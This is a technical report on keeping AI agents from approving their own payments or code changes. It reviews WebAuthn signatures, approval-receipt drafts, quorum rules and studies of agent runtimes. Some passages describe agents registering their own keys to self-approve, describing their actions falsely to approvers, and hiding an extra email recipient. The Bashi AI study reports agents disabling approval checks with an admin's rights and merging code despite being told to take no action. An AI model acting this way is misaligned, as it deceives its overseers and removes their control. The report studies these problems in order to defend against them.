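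## How can an approval be shown to come from a different person?

An approval counts as the second person's only if a human gave it, that human approved this exact payment, and that human is not one of the people behind the request. A phone or security key with a fingerprint or PIN check largely establishes the first condition, and a signature over the payment details establishes the second. The third is harder to establish, and the Internet-Drafts that address it most directly compare the approver's name with the agent's, so Alice can approve a payment that she asked her own agent to prepare.

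*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents help scientists run computing jobs. The platform meets the first condition but not the third. At the middle of its three levels of autonomy, the agent needs the user's confirmation before it submits any job. A human therefore confirms every job, but that human is the user the agent works for. That may be enough for a researcher, but it would not be enough for Alice's payment.

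### Showing that a human acted

A payment system can't distinguish Bob clicking "approve" from an agent clicking it in his browser. WebAuthn, a web standard best known for signing people in without passwords, lets the system require a signature from Bob's phone or security key, which an agent can't easily supply. When Bob enrolls, the device creates a private key, which stays under its control, and a public key, which the payment system stores. To get an approval, the system sends the device a piece of data called a challenge. The device signs it with the private key, and the system checks the signature with the public key.

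The device checks for a person before signing. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), which defines the standard, distinguishes two checks. A test of user presence usually requires only a touch. User verification is meant to tell users apart and requires, for example, a fingerprint, PIN or password. The signed response indicates whether verification took place, so the payment system can reject unverified approvals.

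This stops agents from giving the approval in patterns 1, 3 and 5, and stops the shared agent in pattern 4 from approving for Bob. In pattern 6, Bob has to take out his phone during the meeting. He may still approve the invoice without reading it, but his agent can't approve it for him.

The signature doesn't prove that Bob approved the action. W3C warns that user verification does not give the website "a concrete identification of the user", because several people may have enrolled fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN. If Bob leaves his tablet and its PIN with Alice when he goes on holiday, she can give approvals that look like his.

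The company also has to control who enrolls a key. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe an attack in which an agent registers its own key for a user who doesn't have one yet, then approves its own requests. To prevent this, they require a one-time code, delivered outside the agent's reach, to enroll a user's first key. WebAuthn also allows software on an ordinary computer to hold keys, and Kodathala and colleagues used such software to play the human's part in their experiments. A company can exclude software-held keys by requiring attestation, which is evidence that a key is held in hardware.

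### Showing what the human approved

For signing in, the challenge is just a random number. In an Internet-Draft, Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes deriving it from the action itself. The system first writes an action record. Adapted to the example, with invented names, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "action_type": "wire.release",
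  "target": { "system": "payments.company.example",
              "resource": "payment/4711" },
  "parameters": { "amount": "48000.00", "currency": "USD",
                  "beneficiary_account_hash": "sha256:..." },
  "initiator": "ep:entity:finance-agent-3",
  "policy_id": "ep:policy:new-suppliers@v3",
  "requested_at": "2026-12-01T10:42:07Z"
}
```

The system puts this record into a standard form and computes its hash, a short string that changes if anything in the record changes. The hash goes into a second record, which also names the initiator and the approver. This is a shortened version:

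```json
{
  "action_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "initiator": "ep:entity:finance-agent-3",
  "approver": "ep:approver:bob",
  "required_approvals": 1,
  "nonce": "b64u:R9w1...",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-01T10:57:07Z"
}
```

The hash of the second record becomes the WebAuthn challenge, so Bob's signature covers the supplier's account, the amount and everything else in both records. If Alice's agent changes the bank details after Bob has signed, the hash no longer matches and the payment system rejects the payment. Kodathala and colleagues point out that European rules for online payments already apply a similar principle to bank customers. The code a customer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee, and the customer must see both.

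The nonce, a random value used only once, keeps an old approval from releasing a second payment. *HGC* (2026), a design for keeping control of agents when a company changes AI providers, adds a safeguard by separating the approval of an action from sending it. After approval, the system creates a right to send that request at most once. Immediately before sending, it checks the approval again and uses up the right. A server that crashes and restarts therefore can't pay the supplier twice on one approval.

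The screen remains a weakness because the device signs the challenge without displaying it, so Bob relies on whatever the approval page shows him. Schrock says the "gravest risk in this protocol" is that someone signs one action believing it to be another. The draft therefore requires the approval app to build its display from the action record, not from a separate description. For the most valuable payments, a second screen that the approval service doesn't control must also show the amount and the payee.

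### Approvals in current agent software

In an October 2026 paper, Kodathala and colleagues examined how well ten runtimes connect an approval to what happens afterward. Runtimes are the software packages that developers use to build and run agents. The researchers ran tests on nine and inspected the code of the tenth.

They could test this connection, which they call effect binding, in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed partially and four failed. In LangGraph and Agno, two of the four that failed, anyone able to resume a paused task could change its details and have the changed version run as approved. For example, Bob could approve a payment to one bank account and the agent could pay another. OpenAI's Agents SDK passed because it rejects a resumed task whose details differ from the original. The audit covers each runtime's default behavior, and a careful developer can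 close some of the gaps.

The researchers judged that none of the ten runtimes produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. Most store an approval as an unsigned value in the agent's saved state. An auditor who wanted to know whether Bob had approved the payment would have to trust whoever controls that state.

The paper also measures how much the display affects approvers' decisions. The researchers asked 15 language models from nine vendors to act as approvers, leaving aside whether a company should let a model do this job. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests twice, once from the agent's own description and once from a card that trusted software generated from the actual action.

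| What the approver saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| A card generated from the action | 98% | 16% |

In one attack, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved when shown the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, and refused when shown the card, which listed it. Most of the mistaken refusals came from placeholder text in the test messages, which looked suspicious on the card. Without those refusals, the rate of mistaken refusals would have been about 2 percent.

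No people took part, so the figures don't show how often Bob would catch a false description. A separate test used simulated approvers. When the agent lied about its action, an approver who compared the card with the task let through 3 percent of attacks, but 54 percent if the agent had written the card. An approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on screen let through 54 percent with either card. The payment system should therefore show Bob the payment details from its own record, and probably leave out the agent's summary.

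In experiments, asking for approval on a second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer. But the researchers never tampered with that computer's display, and such tampering is one of the main threats a second device protects against. A key on a phone also produces a signature that an auditor can check later, which the researchers' prompt on the computer did not.

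These results concern only the first two conditions. In the researchers' model, one user owns both the agent and the device that approves its actions, so the system is working as intended when Alice approves her own agent's payment.

### The approver is not the initiator

To separate people, Schrock makes it a design goal that the initiator of an action must not approve it. The corresponding rule, SelfApprovalImpossible, requires the approver on every signature to differ from the initiator, and multiple approvers to all differ from one another.

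The effect of this check depends on who the initiator is. In version 06 of the draft, from July 2026, the initiator is "typically an AI agent or automated process". Suppose Alice asks finance-agent-3 to pay the new supplier. The action record names the agent as initiator. Alice reads the details on her phone, provides her fingerprint and signs. The check passes because finance-agent-3 and Alice have different identifiers, even though Alice both requested and approved the payment.

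This is pattern 2 with much better evidence, but Alice is still the only person who has judged the payment. The receipt shows that someone used her key and passed the device's check, and that the signature covers exactly this payment.

The draft reports that machine-checked formal models prove that self-approval is impossible. The rule they check compares identifiers, so the proofs don't cover who asked the initiator to act. Schrock also warns that the rule can't stop one person who controls several enrolled identities, and leaves that problem to the enrollment process. Stricter enrollment wouldn't help here, because Alice has enrolled only once and her agent isn't enrolled as an approver.

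Version 12, from August 2026, has the same gap because it keeps both the definition of the initiator and the comparison. Like version 06, it has an optional field that can point to an outside record of who delegated work to the agent, but the payment system must not treat this field as proof. Unlike version 06, it requires the approvers named in the request to match a list that the company's policy or authorization server selected independently. This prevents an agent from choosing a convenient approver, but it doesn't exclude Alice, who is on the list while she covers for Bob.

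### Comparing the approver with the people behind the initiator

To fix this, the payment system should compare the approver with each person who could have determined the preparation, a set written α(prepare) in the combined rule. It should accept an approver *p* only if *p* ∉ α(prepare), and it should hold the payment if the requester is unknown or α(prepare) contains no employee. In the table, Olga runs finance-agent-3 and can steer individual payments.

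| Who prepared the payment | Who signs | Draft's check | Repaired check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, by hand | Alice | Refused | Refused |
| finance-agent-3, for Alice | Alice | Passed | Refused |
| finance-agent-3, for Alice | Olga | Passed | Refused |
| finance-agent-3, for Alice | Bob | Passed | Passed |
| finance-agent-3, requester unknown | Bob | Passed | Held until someone identifies the requester |

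The first row assumes that Alice has the same identifier in both roles. In the draft's examples, initiators' names begin with "ep:entity" and approvers' names begin with "ep:approver", so a literal comparison of the names could count Alice as two people even when no agent is involved. The company's directory has to link both names to her.

The company could make this repair without changing Schrock's signature format, by having its policy leave everyone in α(prepare) off the list of eligible approvers for a payment. If Alice, Bob and Olga may normally approve, and Alice and Olga are in α(prepare), only Bob remains. Version 12's check of the approver list would reject a signature from Alice or Olga.

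The names in α(prepare) have to come from a more reliable source than the agent's own claim. They can come from the payment system's history, if it recorded the requester, or from an access token that names the user. A statement signed by the user would be stronger evidence. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that the user sign a record containing the task's limits, its time window and a hash of the operator's instructions. The signed record goes into an append-only log before the agent gets control.

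If Alice had signed such a record, the payment system could find her name in it and refuse her approval. The hash would also help an auditor confirm which version of Olga's instructions the agent had been given, although it wouldn't show who wrote them. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a way to combine such delegation receipts with approval receipts. A system that held both would have the two names it needs to compare.

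### Requiring two signatures

A company can also have two people sign the payment, so that it doesn't need to trace the request. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) describes a policy that lists the eligible approvers and the number of signatures required. Every signature must be valid, refer to the same action and come from someone on the list. By default, all signatures must also be timestamped within 15 minutes of the first.

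Two further checks are meant to ensure that the signatures come from different people. The distinct-person check requires the approvers' identifiers to differ from each other and from the initiator's. The distinct-key check requires different keys, in case someone has enrolled one key under two names. The draft includes a test case for each check, and software that follows the draft must reject both cases.

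Neither check catches Alice if she still has her old approver account and has enrolled a different key for it, because both the names and the keys then differ. Schrock acknowledges this limit. As with ordinary accounts, the company has to know which identities belong to the same person.

If the company does know that, two signatures guarantee that two people approved the payment, whoever asked for it. Suppose Alice's agent prepares the payment and the log doesn't record her request. Alice can sign once, but she needs Bob or another colleague for the second signature. This is the same remedy as asking for one more approval when GitHub doesn't know who requested a code change. It requires an extra signature on each payment.

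Requiring signatures from two people does not guarantee a reviewer who had no part in the preparation. Alice and Olga could provide the two signatures, although one requested the payment and the other could steer the agent. Neither could then have released the money alone. If the company also wants a reviewer who was not involved in the preparation, it needs the comparison with α(prepare).

Some companies may want Bob to sign only after Alice has. The quorum draft has an option for this, in which each later signature covers both the earlier record and its signature. Earlier versions linked only the records to be signed, so approvers could sign in reverse order and still produce a valid chain. Version 04, from September 2026, corrects this, but it still doesn't show that Bob looked at Alice's approval before adding his own.

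Schrock limits the method to rare, high-risk actions so that people don't approve by reflex. Like Reid and colleagues, Schrock also suggests recording how long each approver takes. An extra signer may even make matters worse if each signer assumes that the other has checked.

Both drafts are individual submissions that the IETF has not adopted. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company developing the system. Version 12's check before payment has one reference program with 27 test cases, both from the same project. A company could use the ideas now, but it shouldn't expect different vendors' products to support the format.

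### Separate channels or separate people?

Some products require the approval to arrive through a different channel from the request, but let the same person use both. One example is Alpacon, AlpacaX's system for controlling privileged access to servers. In *Out-of-band approval* (Kwak, August 2026), the company's head of marketing and sales says that an agent's command line or access token can request an action but never approve it. Only the web console or Slack can approve it, once the customer has registered that channel for approvals. Alpacon identifies the channel from the credential, so it doesn't need to determine whether a human or an agent clicked.

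This stops an agent, or a thief with a stolen token, from approving its own request, but Alice can still make a request on the command line and approve it herself in Slack. Kwak describes that as intended. A rule requiring different people is planned, but customers could not turn it on when the article appeared. Kwak notes that NIST's separation of duty control, AC-5, calls for separate people, which separate channels don't provide.

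Kwak defends the choice partly because of small teams. If a company has only one administrator, a rule requiring another person would block every action that needs approval. The company shouldn't have to hire a second administrator just to get approvals. Kwak also considers it normal for administrators to approve their own team's routine work. Alpacon is meant to protect against agents and stolen credentials, not dishonest employees.

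For that threat, the argument is sound. A lone administrator who confirms an agent's commands in Slack has a real chance to catch a mistake or an attack. But if Alice invents a supplier, she will approve the payment on any channel the company gives her. Kwak also acknowledges that the protection fails if Alice lets an agent use a browser already logged in to the web console, because the agent can then use an approval channel.

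Other products make the separation a setting, as *ContextNest* does with its governed mode, which stops even qualified reviewers from approving their own documents. Bravura Security's *About authorization* describes an opposite option in its access management product, which can automatically approve a request if the requester is also an authorizer for that system, so that people don't have to approve their own requests. But if such a person's agent can submit requests in their name, the approval may go through without any human acting.

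Buyers can't rely on a common standard to ensure that the approver is a different person. OpenID Foundation's *ARAP* (2026) specifies how a system requests an approval and receives the result, and the OpenID Foundation (2026) made it an official working group draft in June. It deliberately leaves approval policies and the approver's side of the process to each product. Two products could therefore both follow it even if one lets Alice approve her own request and the other doesn't. A company can check what a product does by having Alice's agent make a harmless test request and having Alice try to approve it from her phone.

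A company with one employee can't have separation of duty, and a separate approval channel may be the best protection available. A company with two or three employees can require a second person to approve the few payments that justify the delay. If Alice handles the accounts and the owner holds the other approval key, the owner can approve the $48,000 payment from a phone in a minute or two, while Alice confirms small payments to known suppliers herself. If a payment is urgent and the owner can't be reached, Alice might have to approve it alone. The system should then record it as an exception approved by the requester, so the owner can review it later and an auditor doesn't mistake it for a payment that two people approved.

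## Can an agent be the second party?

An agent can give a payment a useful second check, but it can't be the second person that separation of duty requires. At most, it can carry out a decision that a second person has already made. Suppose Bob has told his agent to approve the office rent each month, as long as the landlord, bank account and amount stay the same. The agent's approval can reasonably count as Bob's, because he has already decided everything that matters about the payment. But if Alice prepares a $48,000 payment to a supplier Bob has never heard of, the agent's approval can't count as his.

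Companies have reason to want more than this, since the second person is often busy or away. Some products already offer it. GitHub, for example, lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number of approvals a code change needs.

### The case for counting an agent

An approving agent can add a check that the preparing agent cannot skip. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) holds agents to the old principle that whoever produces something should not approve it. It calls a separate checking agent the standard precaution when a language model judges the work. It adds that making independent agents disagree counters a model's tendency to stop reasoning once it is confident in its answer.

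An approving agent also has some advantages over Bob. It can compare every invoice with the supplier's records, however many arrive, and Alice can't bribe it with half the money. People often stop checking. In 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes, users had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, where the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

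Jing's four-role design shows how much a check can achieve when an agent can't easily get around it. Jing used 313 cases, which included ordinary work, openly dangerous operations, disguised versions of those operations, and changes made after approval. Among the 117 disguised operations that could actually run, the rate of successful attacks fell from 98.3 to 7.7 percent. A gate that only matched the text of commands reduced the rate to 43.6 percent, all four roles together reduced it to 30.8 percent, and the sandbox accounted for the remaining reduction. But the final design also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1 percent).

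The sandbox, which is not a party, accounted for the last drop in successful attacks and all six mistaken refusals. The 7.7 percent also relies on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 that tested it took effect. That rate is similar, but these were not the five attacks that the simulation had predicted.

These results don't show that an agent can be an independent approver. Jing did not test who controls the four roles and left collusion between agents out of scope, so one person could have set up all four and got the same figures.

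Jing's gate also applied fixed rules, whereas an approving agent would rely on a language model. When Jing had three language models make the decisions instead, repeated runs on the same case agreed only 49 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. This inconsistency is a problem if Alice can resubmit a refused payment. As an invented example, suppose the approving agent refuses a suspicious payment nine times in ten and decides independently each time. If Alice submits it five times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A refused payment should therefore go to Bob, not back to Alice.

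### The case against

One person may control both agents. Alice can't bribe the approving agent, but if it follows her instructions, she can commit fraud without an accomplice. This is true even if the agent is very good at spotting mistakes such as a mistyped account number.

The other objection is that nobody else is accountable for the approval. If Bob approves a fraudulent payment, the company can ask him what he checked, and he could lose his job, so he has a reason to read the invoice. An agent has no job to lose and no legal duty of loyalty to the company. If its approval is wrong, the company has to question whoever controls the agent, and if that is Alice, there is no second person to question.

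A company could make someone else answerable, such as Olga or Bob. This helps, but that person, rather than the agent, becomes the candidate for second party. The company then has to ask whether that person decided anything about the payment.

### AuthorityLens counts principals

The AuthorityLens framework is the most detailed attempt to count the parties in agent systems. Its basic unit is what Chen and colleagues call a "minimal sufficient coalition", a group that can bring about an outcome but would fail if any member dropped out. An outcome may have several such groups of different sizes. If Alice can release a payment alone, and Bob and Carol can release it together, both groups are minimal, but the payment needs only one principal.

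Chen and colleagues applied this to 599 outcomes in areas such as files, networks, access rights, software delivery and business records. They tested 13 configurations of three coding agents by inspecting the source code and running controlled experiments. For each configuration, they counted the outcomes it could achieve and averaged the size of the smallest group needed for each outcome.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Need 1 / 2 / 3 principals | Mean |
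|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, and Codex Auto | 597 | 318 / 279 / 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 / 0 / 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build, and OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 / 0 / 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 / 473 / 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default with AI review | 552 | 11 / 68 / 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 / 382 / 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with AI review | 552 | 11 / 159 / 382 | 2.672 |
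| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 / 7 / 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with AI review | 552 | 11 / 534 / 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 / 7 / 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan with AI review | 76 | 11 / 58 / 7 | 1.947 |

In Codex's Ask mode, 279 of the 597 outcomes need two principals, the assistant and the user, and the other 318 need one, so the mean is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 = 1.467. Auto mode has the same mean, although an AI reviewer replaces the user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count each reviewer regardless of how independent or careful it is.

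If the user also gave the assistant its task, all 597 outcomes need only one person, so this report calculates a mean of 1 when counting people instead of principals. The mean is also 1 in every other row of the table, including the one with 2.837 principals, when one person runs the agent and answers all its requests. If a colleague answered the requests in Ask mode instead, with the same software settings, 279 outcomes would need two people and the mean would be 1.467.

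### Replicating or separating authority

Adding an agent can give a company another way to make payments or another check on them. Suppose a company that uses finance-agent-3 adds approval-agent-7. The company has replicated authority if either agent can release a payment alone, and it has separated authority between the agents if both have to agree.

Chen and colleagues measure the difference by scoring each principal. For each outcome, a principal gets 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if the smallest minimal group that includes it has two members, and so on. Its score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In Ask mode, Codex's assistant scores (318 + 279/2) ÷ 599 = 0.764. Launching helpers that also score 0.764 doesn't lower the assistant's score, because the helpers replicate its authority. In Gemini's Yolo mode, adding an AI reviewer lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because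 the assistant now needs the reviewer for nearly everything.

An agent can serve as a second party and also be able to act alone. In Auto mode, Codex's AI reviewer is needed for 279 outcomes, but it can bring about 134 outcomes by itself. A company would create a similar situation if it let the agent that approves payments also prepare them.

An agent may also bypass a required check, as with OpenCode's planning mode. When agents avoided the inspection of their commands, Codex's sandbox still protected files outside the workspace, but OpenCode had no such second barrier. The bank connection itself should therefore refuse any payment without a valid approval. Otherwise the preparing agent might reach the bank without going through the approving agent.

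### An agent that cannot grant itself authority

An approving agent would also be a poor check if it could change its own rights. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software developed at Amazon for running agents, in which no agent can grant itself authority. A human makes the first grant. An agent can pass rights to agents it launches, but the software refuses any request for more rights than the launching agent has.

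Under this rule, an agent that may only prepare payments can't launch a helper to approve them. This stops the variant of pattern 3 in which an agent gets around a missing permission by creating another agent. But the rule doesn't stop one person from controlling both steps through two agents. While Alice covers for Bob, for example, she could let one agent prepare payments and another approve them, and neither agent would have granted itself a permission.

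L3M also follows a broader rule that whoever can author an effect may not authorize it. When an agent proposes a risky action, a second model with no tools reviews it. The reviewer is a smaller model by default, or the agent's own model if nobody has configured a smaller one. The action goes ahead if the reviewer judges it safe and the agent still proposes it. The software refers the decision to a human only if the two still disagree after a short exchange. Eisenach and colleagues describe this review as an extra layer of defense and rely on limits to each agent's rights as the actual boundary. A company should be at least as cautious about treating such a reviewer as its second party.

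### Is Bob's standing instruction an approval?

In pattern 6, Bob's agent approves Alice's payment under an instruction to approve anything with a matching invoice. One could reasonably argue that this is Bob's approval, because he has approval rights, he chose the criterion, and he isn't Alice. The company can also hold him responsible for that choice.

Bob's standing instruction does not amount to his approval of the $48,000 payment. He approved only a way of deciding on payments. His instruction doesn't establish that the supplier exists or that the company ordered anything, and Alice can satisfy his criterion by herself because she provides the invoice.

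AuthorityLens supports this distinction. Chen and colleagues treat an existing permission as part of the circumstances, so it adds no principal. A person or agent counts as a principal only if the outcome needs a new decision or action from them. By this method, Bob's instruction from last month does not make him a principal, but his agent is one if the payment needs its decision. The payment then has two principals, Alice and the agent, but Alice is the only person who decided on it.

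L3M allows both very broad and very narrow advance approval. When no human is present and the agent and its reviewer still disagree about an action, the software applies a preset answer. The default is no, but a user can change it to yes, which accepts actions that nobody has proposed yet. By contrast, when a human approves a file of build instructions, the approval covers its exact contents and lapses if anyone edits the file.

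Bob's instruction about the rent resembles the narrow form. When he gave it, he could have specified the payee, account, amount and purpose. The agent only has to confirm that these details have not changed. If the agent also has to judge whether a supplier is genuine, it is making a decision Bob has not made.

It can be impossible to tell afterward whether a person or an agent made a decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team, where Manji is the technical lead. The team required someone other than the author to approve each code change before it could enter the main branch. In two weeks of October 2026, 263 changes passed this check, excluding routine updates by a bot. For 71 of them (27 percent), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account.

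Some of these approvals passed on Manji's own decisions, and Manji had left others to agents with instructions to review critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so Manji can't say how many of the 71 are cases of pattern 6, and points out that they don't prove 71 missing human decisions. In 57 of the 71 approvals, the change also showed signs of an agent's work, so what was recorded as a two-person check may have been little more than one agent approving another's code.

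### When an agent's approval could count

A company could count an agent's approval as Bob's if the agent met the conditions below. These conditions are this report's proposal, and no study has tested them together.

| Condition | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Nobody who could have determined the preparation can steer the approving agent | Olga runs both agents and can edit the instructions of either |
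| The company lets Bob approve in advance, and he answers for the result | Bob set up the agent without telling anyone |
| Bob's instruction settles the payee, account, purpose, maximum amount and end date | The agent approves any payment with a matching invoice |
| The agent checks the payment against a record that the preparing side can't change | Both agents use a supplier file that Alice can edit |
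| Nobody can bypass the agent, and it can't change its own rights or the approval rule | Alice can resubmit a refused payment until it passes |
| The history names the agent, Bob and the version of his instruction | The history only says "approved by Bob" |

The payment system itself should enforce the limits in Bob's instruction. At Bashi AI, an agent explicitly told to research and take no action merged two code changes. Manji also found that 35 of 45 standing corrections to agents existed only as text. If Bob's limit on the rent is $6,000, the payment system should reject any larger payment his agent approves, even if the agent has misread the instruction.

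An agent can't serve as an independent check if it has the rights to remove that check. Agents at Bashi AI used Manji's administrator rights to switch off the approval requirement around individual changes, partly during a recorded emergency. Manji now recommends giving agents their own identities, counting approvals only from listed people, and letting only people change the protection settings. The team had not yet put these measures in place three days after the study ended.

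The condition about separate records also has some support from Bashi AI's two other engineers, who told Manji that reviews were useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. One of them has agents read the code and draft reviews, then checks the agents' findings before deciding. This is a better model for Bob than pattern 6, because he would still decide on each payment. But if he checked only what the agent had found, he could miss whatever it missed.

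The history has to be complete as well as accurate. Jing's system lost up to 31 percent of log entries when eight programs wrote to the log at once, until Jing fixed the fault. If the entry for Alice's preparation were lost, the payment system would have no name to compare with the approver's.

The rent payment can meet all these conditions, but the $48,000 payment can't because Bob hasn't decided on the new supplier. That payment should wait for him or another person. The company may still decide that some small payments don't need a second person and let an agent approve them. It should then record these as automated approvals, so that an auditor doesn't attribute them to Bob.

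### How often does agent self-approval happen?

A search found no study that measures how often people approve their own work through agents. Manji comes closest, but it covers a single team, and the 71 approvals were for colleagues' changes.

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) sorted 29,585 pull requests to public code, mostly from mid-2025, by whether a human or an agent started and approved them. For tools whose agents usually started the work, automated accounts approved fewer than 0.1 percent of the pull requests. But Chung and Hassan treat whoever merged the change as its approver and don't identify the person behind the agent. If Olga asked an agent for a change and merged it herself, they would count it as started by an agent and approved by a human, which is how pattern 2 looks in a log.

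*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked at reviews, which need not include an approval. It found that 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests by agents received no review. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59 percent had only AI reviewers. These figures show that AI review without human review is common, but not whether the person who requested the code also controlled the reviewer.

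*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that third parties approved 24 percent of agents' performance fixes and 41 percent of humans'. When the person running the agent could merge changes, projects accepted the agent's fixes much as they accepted a maintainer's own work. This is consistent with people accepting their own agents' code, but a change with no approval is different from one whose approval only appears to come from a second person. To count self-approval, researchers would need to know who requested each change and who controlled each approver.
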